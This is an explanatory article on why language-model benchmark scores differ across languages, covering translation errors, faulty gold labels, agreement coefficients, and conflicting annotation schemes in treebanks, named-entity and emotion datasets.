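# Comparing language models across languages: identical tasks, differing labels and the case for language-specific tasks

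## What must be equal before scores in two languages can be compared?

Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,000 benchmarks that cover languages other than English. Researchers often give a model the same task in each language and compare the scores. A lower score in Korean than in English may mean that the model is worse at Korean, but the texts, the answer key and the meaning of the labels may also differ between the two versions, and any of these differences can change the score.

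On 2 December 2026 ServiceNow, which sells software for customer service and office administration, reported a large gap of this kind in Bogavelli's post *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (2026). The post covered six voice agents, which hold a spoken conversation with a caller and carry out requests such as rebooking a flight. The agents handled 213 scenarios in nine languages, and all six did worse outside English. Accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points and conversational experience by 11, according to both Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an automated French summary of the post, and AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026).

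Individual results vary widely around the averages. Le Fil IA reports that accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and only 6 in German. An agent from Cartesia scored 86% in English but 32% in Japanese. A version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 50% in Japanese, so a Japanese buyer who relied on the English ranking would have chosen badly. Of 384 comparisons with English, 153 showed a statistically significant loss.

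No agent passed more than 12% of the scenarios in all nine languages. This measure is harsh because a scenario counts only if the agent passes it in every language. An agent's score therefore cannot exceed its pass rate in its worst language, which was 32% for Cartesia's agent. An agent that passed 80% of the scenarios in each language, with its failures falling at random, would pass only about 13% in all nine (0.8⁹).

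### What a score depends on

The 17 points describe the agents' skill only if nothing else that affects the score differs between the languages. A score counts how often a model's output matches the *gold label*, the answer that a dataset treats as correct. In ServiceNow's benchmark, the gold label is the state a database should be in after the call, such as the contents of an airline's records. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (2026) explains how the company produced these labels. A language model worked through each scenario, given the caller's goal and the starting database, and the final state of the database became the gold label. Reviewers checked by hand that each scenario had exactly one correct resolution. The company then ran three leading models on text-only versions and investigated every scenario on which any of them scored zero. These checks were careful, but they covered the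 benchmark as it was in June 2026, before other languages were added, and a request with one correct outcome in English may have two when translated into Japanese.

For many other tasks, people supply the gold labels. For example, annotators mark a comment "toxic" or "not toxic" by following an *annotation scheme*, the set of labels and the written rules for applying them. Two sensible schemes can differ on whether an insult counts as toxic when the writer is quoting someone else. A model that labels such a comment the same way under both schemes will lose points under one of them.

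A test's *construct* is the ability or behaviour that its makers want to measure. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give the example of a heart-rate monitor clamped onto a robot arm, which may return a number even though the robot has no pulse. They mainly criticise giving language models psychological tests designed for people, but their argument covers moving a test from any group to another, and they include languages among the groups. They argue that if a test does not work equally well for two groups, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Psychologists say that such a test lacks measurement invariance.

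Researchers obtain tests in several languages in two main ways. A *translated test* is written in one language, usually English, and then translated into the others. If the translation is faithful, the result is *parallel data*, meaning texts in several languages that express the same content sentence by sentence. A *native test* is created in the language it examines, for example with questions from local exams or newspapers. Translated tests usually come with a *uniform task*, which has one task definition and one set of label names for every language. For example, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models, translated the same prompts into ten languages for *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) and looked for changes in how two models responded. With a *language-specific task*, researchers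 choose or build the task, the labels or the whole test for one language, and other languages need not use the same ones.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, describe their parallel test as one that "allows for fair comparisons" across languages. If each language had different questions, a difference in scores could come from either the model or the questions. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) adds the condition that people must have checked the translations, since machine translation alone cannot guarantee that the items are comparable.

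### Same text, same label names, same construct

When a paper reports "the same task in nine languages", "same" can refer to the text, the label names or the construct. Two datasets share a text when their sentences express the same content. They share label names when both have, for example, a column headed "toxic". They share a construct when doing well on both takes the same ability. A reader can check the text and label names by opening the files. Claims about skill depend on the construct, and showing that two datasets share one requires an argument.

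A task with the same text in two languages can measure different skills in each. Suppose a caller reads out a booking code containing the letter Q. In English, this tests whether the agent hears well. AI in Testing Daily reports from ServiceNow's results that in Japanese the letter Q and the number 9 both sound like *kyū*. The same code therefore also tests whether the agent notices the ambiguity and asks about it, so an agent that hears equally well in both languages could still score lower in Japanese.

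Scores can also share a label while measuring different constructs. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents in English and five other languages and scored whether the agents' speech in those five was natural. Native speakers also wrote checks for each language. The Hindi checks covered forms of address and whether the agent's verbs agreed with its gender, the Korean checks covered honorifics for the subject of the sentence, and the Mandarin checks covered sentence-final particles. Natural speech therefore requires different things in each language. The researchers declined to rank the languages because the naturalness scores share no common scale and because each language version is, in their words, "a complete localized system".

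Two tests can measure the same construct without using the same text. For example, a reading test based on Finnish newspapers and one based on Portuguese newspapers could measure the same ability. But their scores would still depend on which newspapers had harder sentences, so measuring the same construct is necessary but not sufficient for comparing scores.

### Where a gap can come from

A *confound* is anything that varies along with language and could by itself explain a difference in scores. Researchers usually think of model skill as the explanation, but at least five other things could also explain the difference.

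- Item difficulty: a faithful translation can still be a harder question. ServiceNow grounded its healthcare scenarios in American rules on insurance and medical leave, and kept the business rules when it adapted the scenarios to other languages. A caller speaking French presumably still asks about leave under American law, which a model will have met far more often in English.
- Annotation rules: two teams can draw the border of a category in different places, as the makers of treebanks (collections of sentences annotated for grammar) have often done.
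- Label meaning, or *label semantics*: what a label conveys to the people who apply it and to the model that reads or produces it. "Offensive" and its dictionary equivalent may differ in strength.
- Text quality: a bad translation can make an item unanswerable. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a puzzle that lost the clause "than the other N combined" on its way into Chinese, which left a comparison with nothing to compare. All twelve models scored zero on it.
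- Script and tokenization, the step that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. A word that forms one piece in English may form several in Bengali, and a scoring program may stumble over an unfamiliar numeral or decimal comma.

Translation faults and scoring errors can account for nearly all of a gap between languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, tested a range of models on 250 school maths problems and found that GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. After they repaired faulty questions and changed the scoring program so that it could read numbers in the French format, the gap shrank to 1.2 points, or three questions. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that translation faults are associated with lower accuracy in other tests too, even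 after controlling for whether the model could answer the English original.

Some gaps between languages are probably real. Ray and colleagues kept the underlying tasks and scoring fixed and had native speakers review each version, yet task completion was still 14.7 points lower in Korean than in English and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin, while Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English. Korean also ranks near the bottom in ServiceNow's benchmark. Together, the two results are decent evidence that something about Korean calls goes wrong.

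The cause of these failures is harder to classify. Ray and colleagues traced much of the loss to the step where the agent looks up the customer's account. Exact lookup succeeded in 81–85% of English calls but only 26–56% of Korean ones. Korean callers give the family name first, and the agents often entered the names in that order into a form that puts the given name first. One could fairly call this a lack of skill, since a competent Korean clerk would not do it, or the result of asking Korean callers to fit a database laid out for English names. ServiceNow also builds account checks into all its domains, so the two benchmarks may agree partly because they share this design.

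When the researchers replaced names spelled in Latin letters in the database with names in the local script, an agent running on OpenAI's model went from completing 36.7% of tasks to 53.3% in Mandarin, but from 63.3% to 36.7% in Hindi. The scores of the agent running on Google's model did not change in either language. With 30 tasks and one attempt at each, the changes amount to five tasks in Mandarin and eight in Hindi, so they are weak evidence about the effect of script in general. Still, they make it hard to treat a model's Mandarin score as a fixed property of the model.

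A more systematic way to separate causes is to change one layer at a time. *SEATauBench* (2026) describes a test for Southeast Asian languages that starts with everything in English. One version translates only the conversation, and another translates only the descriptions of the tools that the agent can use. The programs behind the tools never change. If translating the conversation lowers scores but translating the tool descriptions does not, the problem is in the conversation. The agent may not be the only cause, however, because a second AI system plays the customer, and its behaviour may also change with the language.

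### What wrong gold labels do to a score

Errors in the answer key deserve a worked example, because they can produce a gap with no difference in skill at all. Take a task with two labels and a model that gives the truly correct label 90% of the time in each of two languages. In language A 4% of the gold labels are wrong, and in language B 15% are. The model matches the gold label in two situations: when both are right, and when both are wrong, since with only two labels there is just one wrong answer to give. If p is the model's true accuracy, e is the share of wrong gold labels, and the two sorts of error are independent, then

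expected score = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

This gives 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 86.8% for language A and 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% for language B. The scores would differ by 8.8 points even though the model is equally good in both languages.

This gap is larger for better models. It equals (2p − 1) times the difference between the two answer keys' error rates, where p is the model's true accuracy, so a model with 60% true accuracy would show a gap of 2.2 points and a perfect model would show one of 11. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining score gap between two languages may therefore come from errors in the answer keys.

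The assumption that annotators' and models' errors are independent matters a good deal. Both may well make errors on the same ambiguous sentences, and errors that coincide count as matches. If the overlap were as large as possible, the model would score 94% in language A and 95% in language B, even though B has the worse labels. With no overlap, the scores would be 86% and 75%. So a researcher who knows only that B has more label errors cannot tell how far off B's score is, or even whether B will look worse than A.

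If the errors are independent and the error rate e is known for each language, the true accuracy is p = (score − e)/(1 − 2e), which gives 90% for both languages here. But finding e requires a manual audit. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports one on MILU, a test in Indian languages. Cleaning up the faulty items raised the scores of three models by 1.4 to 1.6 points on average, and the gain varied by language. That is far less than in the invented example, but enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

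### How far annotators agree

Most datasets come without such an audit. What their makers often report is an *agreement coefficient*, a measure of how far two annotators who labelled the same items agree beyond what chance would give. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

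Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of items. If each uses the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.80, which most researchers would accept as good. If both use the same label 95% of the time, as might happen with toxic comments on a polite forum, chance agreement rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is then −0.005/0.095, or about −0.05, even though the annotators still agree on 90% of items.

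Kappa is working correctly here. If two annotators each mark five of 100 comments as toxic and disagree on ten, they never marked the same comment, so they have no agreement on the label that matters. But the two kappas cannot be compared as measures of how carefully the annotators worked in each language. If toxic comments are common in one language's sample and rare in the other's, equally careful annotators can get very different kappas.

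A fixed kappa threshold also requires more raw agreement when labels are skewed. Ray and colleagues accepted an AI grader's verdicts only where, among other conditions, its kappa with human labels exceeded 0.60. That takes agreement on just over 80% of items when labels split evenly, but more than 96% when they split 95 to 5. Their grader for naturalness reached a kappa of 0.965 in Spanish and 0.634 in Hindi. Skewed labels probably do not explain the low Hindi figure, since between a third and a little over half of the agents' Hindi utterances failed the check, which is fairly close to an even split. More likely, the grader matched human judgements better in Spanish, though with about 60 examples per language neither kappa is precise. Even this tentative inference depends on knowing the label frequencies, which is a good reason to publish them alongside any kappa, together with the raw agreement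 on each label.

Annotators can also agree perfectly and still be wrong if they follow the same mistaken rule. A Finnish team and a Portuguese team could each reach a kappa of 0.9 while using handbooks that would have them label the same sentence differently.

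## How do differing annotation rules change a score?

The Danish and Swedish treebanks are a well-documented case of careful teams following conflicting handbooks. The task was dependency parsing, in which a program identifies the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In "old houses", "old" depends on "houses", and linguists call "houses" the *head* of "old". The heads that annotators mark in a treebank are the gold labels. The simplest score, the *unlabelled attachment score*, is the percentage of words for which the program finds the right head.

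McDonald, Petrov and Hall (2011), in *Multi-Source Transfer of Delexicalized Dependency Parsers*, trained parsers on one language and ran them on another, trying every pairing of nine European languages. The parsers used only parts of speech, such as noun and verb, not the words themselves, so a parser trained on Danish could process Swedish without any Swedish vocabulary. Danish was the worst source for Swedish, even though the two languages are closely related. The parser trained on Danish found the right head for 44.5% of Swedish words, while the one trained on Portuguese found it for 66.8%.

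In *Universal Dependency Annotation for Multilingual Parsing*, McDonald, Nivre and colleagues (2013) attributed the Danish result "solely" to divergent annotation schemes. The other 2011 results support this. Danish was the worst source for seven of the eight other languages, so the problem was not specific to Swedish. Yet a parser trained and tested on Danish scored 79.2%, about the same as the Spanish and Italian parsers on their own languages, so the Danish annotators had evidently been consistent but followed different rules. In "the old house", they made "the" the head of both "old" and "house", whereas most other treebanks made "house" the head.

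### Scores under shared rules

The 2013 team built treebanks for six languages under a single scheme. For English and Swedish, they converted existing treebanks automatically. For German, French, Spanish and Korean, annotators started from the English guidelines and added a label only when they found something that English lacks. This produced some accidental differences. The German annotators had invented a label for compound adjectives, and the Korean annotators had invented one for compound verbs. The team merged both with the English label for compound nouns, then repeated the transfer experiment.

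| Training language | Swedish score in 2011, separate rules | Swedish score in 2013, shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 44.5% | – |
| Spanish | 46.3% | 66.8% |
| German | 57.0% | 65.9% |
| English | 58.3% | 70.6% |
| Portuguese | 66.8% | – |
| Swedish | 84.8% | 80.0% |

The Swedish test sentences were the same in both years, but the 2013 parser used a richer set of clues, which could account for part of the improvement. However, a better parser should also have scored higher when trained on Swedish itself, and that score fell by almost five points. Most of the 12-point gain when training on English therefore probably came from the shared annotation rules. The Spanish and German gains are harder to interpret because those treebanks also contained new sentences.

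Danish was not among the six languages, so the 2013 results cannot show whether shared rules would have improved its results. Rosa and Žabokrtský (2015), in *KLcpos3*, came closer to testing this. They used 30 treebanks that Rosa and others had already converted automatically to one scheme. A parser trained on Danish still scored only 49.8% on Swedish, against 61.6% for one trained on German. Either "solely" was too strong, or the conversion left some of the old differences in place. Incomplete conversion is quite possible, since most of the 30 treebanks had no words tagged as determiners, which Rosa and Žabokrtský attribute partly to the annotation and conversion.

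Dutch gives better evidence that the rules mattered. Danish was the worst of eight source languages for parsing Dutch in 2011, with 38.7%, but the best of 29 in the converted treebanks, with 57.9%. The parser had also changed, but that would not normally move a language from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

A footnote in the 2011 paper reports scores for two parsers trained on different English datasets and tested on Spanish sentences of up to ten words. One scored 58.0% and the other 69.3%, a difference that McDonald and colleagues attribute to annotation standards. Readers could have reached quite different conclusions about how well English grammar transfers to Spanish, depending on which score they saw.

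### Two analyses of one phrase

The phrase "lives in Paris" shows how a parser can lose so many points without misinterpreting the phrase. Some schemes make the preposition "in" the head of the noun "Paris", and others do the reverse. In both, the main verb, "lives", is the root, meaning that it has no head.

| Word | Head if "in" governs "Paris" | Head if "Paris" governs "in" |
|---|---|---|
| lives | none (root) | none (root) |
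| in | lives | Paris |
| Paris | in | lives |

A parser that is perfect under the first scheme gets only "lives" right under the second, so it scores one in three. Under both schemes, the phrase means that Paris is where someone lives.

For each preposition, the parser gets two words wrong, the preposition itself and its noun. Its score therefore falls by about twice the share of prepositions and postpositions (which follow their noun) in the text. *Parsing Natural Language Sentences by Semi-supervised Methods* (Rosa, 2015) gives this share for several treebanks, including 1% in Hungarian, 8% in English, 15% in Spanish and 19% in Hindi and Japanese. An otherwise perfect parser with the wrong rule would thus score roughly 98% in Hungarian, 84% in English, 70% in Spanish and 62% in Hindi and Japanese. These scores differ only because some languages use prepositions or postpositions more often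 than others, but they could be mistaken for a ranking of the parser's skill in the five languages. Hungarian has the highest score because it mostly uses case endings instead of separate words.

Annotation rules can also affect scores when the training and test data follow the same rules, because some are easier to learn. Rosa tested both treatments of prepositions on 30 treebanks. A parser trained on the language it was tested on scored 0.77 points higher on average with prepositions as heads, apparently because a preposition helps show where its phrase attaches. A parser trained on 29 other languages scored 0.26 points higher with the opposite rule, because that rule makes the trees of different languages more alike.

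These effects are small, but they come from a single rule. Rosa also compared two complete schemes. The same parser averaged 80.5% under one developed in Prague and 76.5% under one based on work at Stanford. Part of the difference came from the full stop at the end of a sentence, which the Stanford scheme attaches in a way that was hard for this parser to learn. Without punctuation, the scores were 80.2% and 76.8%. Two languages with equally consistent treebanks could therefore score three or four points apart just because their annotators chose different schemes.

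### Universal Dependencies

Universal Dependencies is a collaborative project that publishes one set of grammatical labels and rules for all languages, together with treebanks that follow them. It combined the 2013 scheme with several similar efforts. The first release had ten treebanks, and by 2023 the project had more than 200, covering over 100 languages.

The rules of Universal Dependencies make "Paris" the head of "in". Content words are generally heads, and grammatical words such as prepositions depend on them. McDonald and colleagues had recommended this in 2013, although their own scheme made prepositions the heads. They reasoned that languages such as Finnish often use a case ending where English uses a preposition. Finnish expresses "in Paris" with the single word *Pariisissa*. If content words are heads, both languages have a direct link between the verb and the city. If prepositions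 are heads, the English link runs through "in", which has no separate equivalent in the Finnish phrase.

The same choice can change what linguists conclude about the languages themselves. One common measure of a sentence's complexity is the average distance between a word and its head. If "in" is the head of "Paris", both links in "lives in Paris" join neighbouring words, and the average distance is 1. Under the Universal Dependencies rule, the link from "Paris" to "lives" spans two positions, and the average rises to 1.5. The Finnish phrase has one link, with a distance of 1 under either rule. By this measure, the English phrase is as complex as the Finnish one under the first rule and 50% more complex under the second. Using one scheme for both languages makes the numbers consistent, but the result still depends on the scheme. Such choices also affect grammar tests that researchers generate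 from treebanks.

### Inconsistency under common rules

People can apply the same rules differently, and separate groups annotated or converted most of the treebanks in Universal Dependencies. Wisniewski and Yvon (2019), in *How Bad are PoS Taggers in Cross-Corpora Settings?*, measured the consequences within single languages, so differences between languages can't explain the results. They tested part-of-speech taggers, which are programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A tagger trained on one French treebank mislabeled 2.8% of the words in that treebank's test set and 7.0% in another French test set.

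The usual explanation is that the second test set contains unfamiliar kinds of text. To find out how much of the problem came from the labels, Wisniewski and Yvon used a method called annotation variation, which lists every sequence of words that occurs in two places with different tags. Some of these differences are legitimate. The French *la porte*, for example, needs different tags when it means "the door" and when it means "carry her", as in *je la porte*. The researchers therefore concentrated on sequences for which two treebanks had no tagging in common, since at least one reading of a truly ambiguous phrase would probably have appeared in both.

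This filter worked fairly well. A manual check of 580 such sequences from two English treebanks found 407 inconsistencies. For example, one annotator had tagged "United States" as an adjective and a noun, and another as two proper nouns. The contraction "n't" was always a particle in one treebank but sometimes an adverb in the other.

Wisniewski and Yvon then corrected almost 2,000 tags by hand in a French training set and the test set of a different French treebank. The tagger's error rate on that test set fell from 6.78% to 5.11%. Its error rate on text from its own treebank was 4.51%, so the move to another treebank had originally added 2.27 points, and the corrections removed 1.67 of them. Disagreement between annotators therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent difficulty with unfamiliar text. The true share may be higher, since they corrected only word sequences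 that appeared in both datasets.

The annotation variation method cannot compare Danish with Swedish, because it needs the same words to appear in both treebanks. Inconsistencies between languages are therefore harder to find with a program, but researchers have found some by looking at one construction at a time. In 2018, Bouma and colleagues looked at words like "there" in "there is a problem" and found that annotators of different languages used the label for such words differently in comparable sentences.

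*Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?* (Zeldes and Schneider, 2023) examined whether English annotation had become more consistent. Zeldes and Schneider, who both help maintain the project's data, trained a parser on each of six successive releases of the two largest English treebanks, EWT and GUM. They used the same GUM documents throughout, and the contents of EWT do not change, so any improvement had to come from revised annotation. The scores below count a word as correct only if both its head and the label on the link are right.

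| Training data | Test data | Release 2.6 | Release 2.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | EWT | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| GUM | EWT | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| GUM | GUM | 87.9% | 89.5% |
| EWT | GUM | 83.9% | 84.7% |

All four scores rose, which suggests that the annotation became more consistent within each treebank and probably between them. But the gap between the two parsers narrowed only on EWT, where the parser trained on GUM went from 8.5 points behind the one trained on EWT to 6.6. On GUM, the parser trained on EWT went from 4.0 points behind to 4.7. Differences in genre explain part of the remaining gaps, but Zeldes and Schneider also list contradictions that the maintainers had yet to resolve. For example, the head of "Hong Kong" is "Kong" in EWT and "Hong" in GUM, and the number in "Page 3" has a different label in each.

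English has more annotators and more active maintenance than most languages, so smaller languages are unlikely to be annotated more consistently. Revisions also complicate comparisons over time. The parser trained on GUM scored 2.5 points higher on EWT in the later release with no change to its design. If a study takes its Finnish score from one release and its English score from another, the difference may therefore come from the releases rather than the languages.

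### When the grammar really differs

Even perfectly consistent annotation would leave some gaps between languages. In Universal Dependencies, for example, English and French annotators both attach adjectives to nouns. Yet in *Zero-resource Dependency Parsing* (Aufrant, Wisniewski and Yvon, 2016), a parser trained on English parts of speech attached 91.1% of adjectives correctly in English but only 50.8% in French.

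The cause was word order. In the English treebank, 93% of adjectives come before their noun, while in the French one 72% come after it. The parser was right on 96.8% of French adjectives that precede the noun, a higher share than in English, but on only 34.5% of those that follow it.

Aufrant and colleagues confirmed this explanation by rearranging the English training sentences so that more adjectives followed their nouns, without changing the links between the words. The parser then correctly attached 90.4% of the French adjectives that follow their noun, and it did no worse on the others. Correcting the labels had closed most of the gap in the French tagging experiment. This gap closed when only the word order changed, so it came from a difference between the languages.

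### Labels for meaning

Labels for meaning can differ in subtler ways than rules about heads. CoNLL-2009 was a public competition in which programs had to identify who did what to whom in seven languages. All the datasets used the same file format, with a column for the role that each participant plays, but the English data had numbered labels such as A0 and A1 in this column, while the Czech data had labels such as ACT, for actor, and PAT, for patient.

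The English label A0 and the Czech label ACT follow different rules. In "Anna opened the door", the English rules label Anna A0 and the door A1. In "the door opened", the door is still A1 because it is still the thing that opens. The Czech scheme gives the actor label, ACT, to a verb's only core participant, so the door in the equivalent Czech sentence is ACT. A program could score 85% on each dataset while learning a different rule from each, and renaming the labels would not make the scores comparable.

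*Universal NER* (Mayhew, Blevins and colleagues, 2023) was designed to avoid this problem. *Named entity recognition* (NER) means finding the names in a text and classifying what each one refers to. Volunteers in 13 languages followed a common handbook with only three labels: person, organisation and location. For six of the languages, they labelled the same 1,000 sentences in translation. If names were used, translated and labelled the same way in all six, each sentence would contain the same number of entities in every language.

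The Chinese version matched the other languages' entity counts in only 50.4% of sentences. Average agreement for the other five languages, which include the closely related German and Swedish, ranged from 71.7% to 75.6%. Much of this disagreement doesn't show in the overall totals. The English dataset has 1,038 entities and the Russian one 1,036, but their distributions across the three labels differ.

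### Annotator error and linguistic difference

To find out why Chinese stood out, Mayhew and colleagues checked the discrepancies between Chinese and English by hand. Some arose because annotators confused organisations with locations, which the handbook distinguishes by context. A restaurant is a location when someone goes there to eat and an organisation when it hires a chef. Short or informal texts often lack the context to tell which is meant, and annotators of the same language also disagree about it.

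However, this confusion cannot explain the 50.4%. If one annotator calls a restaurant a location and another calls it an organisation, both have still marked one entity, and the counts match. The low figure must come from entities that annotators marked in one language and not in the other. The audit turned up several reasons for this:

- Chinese uses the name of a country directly before a noun where English uses an adjective. The Chinese for "South Korean company" is literally "South Korea company", so the annotator marked a location. The English annotator marked nothing, because "South Korean" is not a name under the rules. The audit found more than 30 cases of this kind.
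- Chinese writers often spell a foreign name in Chinese characters and then repeat it in Latin letters in brackets. The annotators counted both, so one saint became two persons.
- Translators sometimes add or remove a name. In one sentence the Chinese version names Obama, and the English version has "he".

Annotators' mistakes also contribute. Chinese has no capital letters to signal a name, and Mayhew and colleagues suspect that this leads annotators to make more errors.

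Agreement between annotators of the same language helps show how much of a difference between languages could be error. Two people labelled a fifth of the documents in the Chinese version. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 for persons and 0.75 for locations. The extra persons in Chinese are probably not due to random error, and the repeated names explain them much better. For locations, the two annotators disagreed often enough that a difference from English could easily be random error. A fairer check would count how often two annotators of the same language find the same number of entities in a sentence, since the 50.4% is based on that measure. The project has not published this figure.

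A model's score can therefore depend on how well it has learned the annotation rules as well as the language. Mayhew and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on English labels and tested it on the parallel Chinese sentences. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After training on all the project's training sets, which cover nine languages including Chinese, it scored 0.86. The two scores don't show how much of the improvement came from learning Chinese and how much from learning the Chinese annotation rules, under which a country name before a noun counts as a location and a repeated name counts twice. A model trained only on English could interpret "South Korea company" correctly but be marked wrong for leaving the country name unlabelled, as English annotators do. Labels for emotion or offence depend more on judgement, so they leave even more room for such differences.

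### What harmonising gains and loses

If the schemes are the problem, researchers can convert them to a common one. This works well when both schemes record the same information in different forms. For example, a program can turn one analysis of "lives in Paris" into the other by swapping two links. When Rosa converted treebanks from one treatment of prepositions to the other and back, about 98% of words ended up with their original head, a small loss compared with the damage from mismatched rules.

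When one scheme draws finer distinctions than another, a program can convert labels only from the finer scheme to the coarser one. It can merge "dual" and "plural" into "more than one", but it cannot recover the dual from the merged label. McDonald and colleagues accepted this kind of loss when they merged purpose clauses, such as "to win" in "she trained to win", with other adverbial clauses, because annotators had not distinguished them consistently across languages. The merged labels allow a fairer comparison, but researchers cannot use them to test whether a parser recognises purpose clauses.

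In 2019 Van Gysel and colleagues proposed a way to keep the finer distinctions. They arrange labels in a lattice, a network in which broad categories branch into narrower ones. Annotators use the level of detail that suits their language, and researchers compare languages at the most detailed level those languages share. For grammatical number, the broad labels might be "one" and "more than one", with "more than one" divided into "exactly two" and "three or more". An annotator of Slovene, which has a dual form, would use the narrower labels, while an English annotator would stop at "more than one".

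A lattice can also handle categories that overlap. Suppose a second language distinguishes "a few" from "many". "A few" can include two, three or four things, so it is neither a kind of "exactly two" nor a broader version of it. The two languages can be compared only at "more than one".

Comparing at the broader level loses information. For example, a set of 100 nouns in a language with a dual might contain 60 singulars, 10 duals and 30 plurals. If a model labels six of the duals as plural and gets everything else right, it scores 94% with the narrow labels and 100% with the broad ones. The broad score is the right one to compare with an English score, but it leaves out all six mistakes, which concern a distinction that speakers of the language use every day. Researchers who publish both scores avoid most of this loss.

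Treebanks that share labels can also differ in what counts as a word. In their 2013 treebanks, McDonald and colleagues left Korean particles, which serve some of the same functions as English prepositions, attached to their nouns. A phrase with three words in English may therefore have two in Korean, so a single wrong head affects 33% of the phrase in English and 50% in Korean. The researchers give this difference as one reason Korean stood apart from the other five languages in their results.

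Broad labels also don't guarantee that annotators will apply them alike. Universal NER has only three labels, yet two annotators of the parallel Russian sentences reached an agreement of just 0.53 on organisations. A clearer handbook might raise that figure, but "South Korean company" would remain a problem. The project could tell Chinese annotators to ignore country names before nouns, but this would impose a distinction from English grammar on Chinese. Or it could tell English annotators to mark "South Korean" as a location, but this would turn a test of finding names into a test of finding references to places. Either rule would bring the counts closer together but change what the test measures in one of the two languages.

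## Does the same label mean the same thing in every language?

"Person", "organisation" and "location" have close equivalents in most languages, but some labels have none. In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) compared how Wikipedia's language editions describe the same people. To train a program for this, they had annotators read newspaper sentences and rate the *agency* of the grammatical subject, meaning how active and in control that person is. The choice of verb can change a person's apparent agency a good deal. In the English article on Alan Turing, he accepts hormone injections, while in the Spanish one he chooses them and in the Russian one he prefers them.

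The team planned to collect ratings in English, Russian, Chinese and French. The Russian, Chinese and French translators found no single word for "agency", so they combined other words to define it. Few people know the English term in this sense either, so annotators answered three preparatory questions about every sentence. Hardly anyone took up the Chinese and French tasks, and the team eventually replaced those languages with Spanish.

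The rewording doesn't seem to have confused the Russian annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that works like kappa but allows more than two annotators, was 0.23 for agency in Russian, 0.24 in Spanish and 0.20 in English. All three values are low, though, and agreement among Russians cannot show that they were rating the same thing as Americans.

Park and colleagues compared ratings across languages using 125 Russian and 135 Spanish verbs with English equivalents. They checked how often a verb's rating in a Russian or Spanish sentence differed from the average rating of its English equivalent. As a baseline, they checked how often it differed from the verb's average rating in its own language. Annotators had also rated the subject's power over the object and the writer's feelings about each.

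| What annotators rated | Russian, own-language average | Russian, English average | Spanish, own-language average | Spanish, English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 30.9% differ | 51.2% | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| Power | 24.5% | 37.6% | 26.7% | 51.1% |
| Feeling about subject | 18.4% | 21.6% | 29.6% | 34.8% |
| Feeling about object | 23.6% | 30.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |

Using English ratings added 13 to 24 points of mismatch for agency and power, but only 3 to 7 for positive and negative feeling. Some increase would occur even if the labels meant the same in both languages, because the own-language average includes the ratings it is checked against. But that advantage applies to every row, so it can't easily explain why agency and power transfer so much worse than feeling.

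### Emotion words

Vocabulary shows a similar pattern. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson et al., *Science*, 2019) examined 2,474 spoken languages for *colexification*, the use of one word for two related ideas. In English, for example, "funny" can mean amusing or strange. If many languages in a family use one word for two emotions, those emotions are probably close in meaning for speakers of those languages.

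The resulting networks of emotion words varied significantly between language families, and families spoken near each other had more similar networks. All families, however, separated emotions mainly by whether they are pleasant and how much they arouse the body. A label such as "negative" should therefore keep its meaning across languages better than "anger" or "disgust". This evidence is indirect, since people can distinguish two feelings that share a word, but it fits the ratings of Russian and Spanish verbs.

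Many datasets nevertheless need the finer labels. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, most of which have few such resources. Fluent speakers marked each text for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, or as neutral. The six emotions are essentially those that the psychologist Paul Ekman treated as basic. Annotators could choose several, and rated the strength of each from 0 to 3. They judged what most people would think the speaker felt, which may not be what the speaker really felt.

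Annotators in every language had to fit emotions into these six categories. After a pilot, the team told Algerian Arabic annotators that bitterness or jealousy might involve both anger and sadness. This advice probably made their labels more consistent with one another. But a jealous remark could now be labelled both angry and sad in the Algerian data, and only angry in a language whose annotators received no such advice.

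The final label sets also differ slightly. English has no disgust label and Afrikaans no surprise label, because annotators found too few examples. The usual score for this task is the average *F1* over the emotions, where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an emotion or detects one that isn't there. A model with an F1 of 0.5 on disgust and 0.8 on everything else would score 0.75 in most languages but 0.80 in English, where the average leaves out disgust.

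### How many annotators make a text angry

Using the same rule to combine annotators' judgements can also change what a label means if the number of annotators differs between languages. In BRIGHTER, a text counts as angry if at least two annotators see some anger and the average rating exceeds 0.5. Most Tatar texts had two annotators, Swahili texts three, Latin American Spanish five and German seven.

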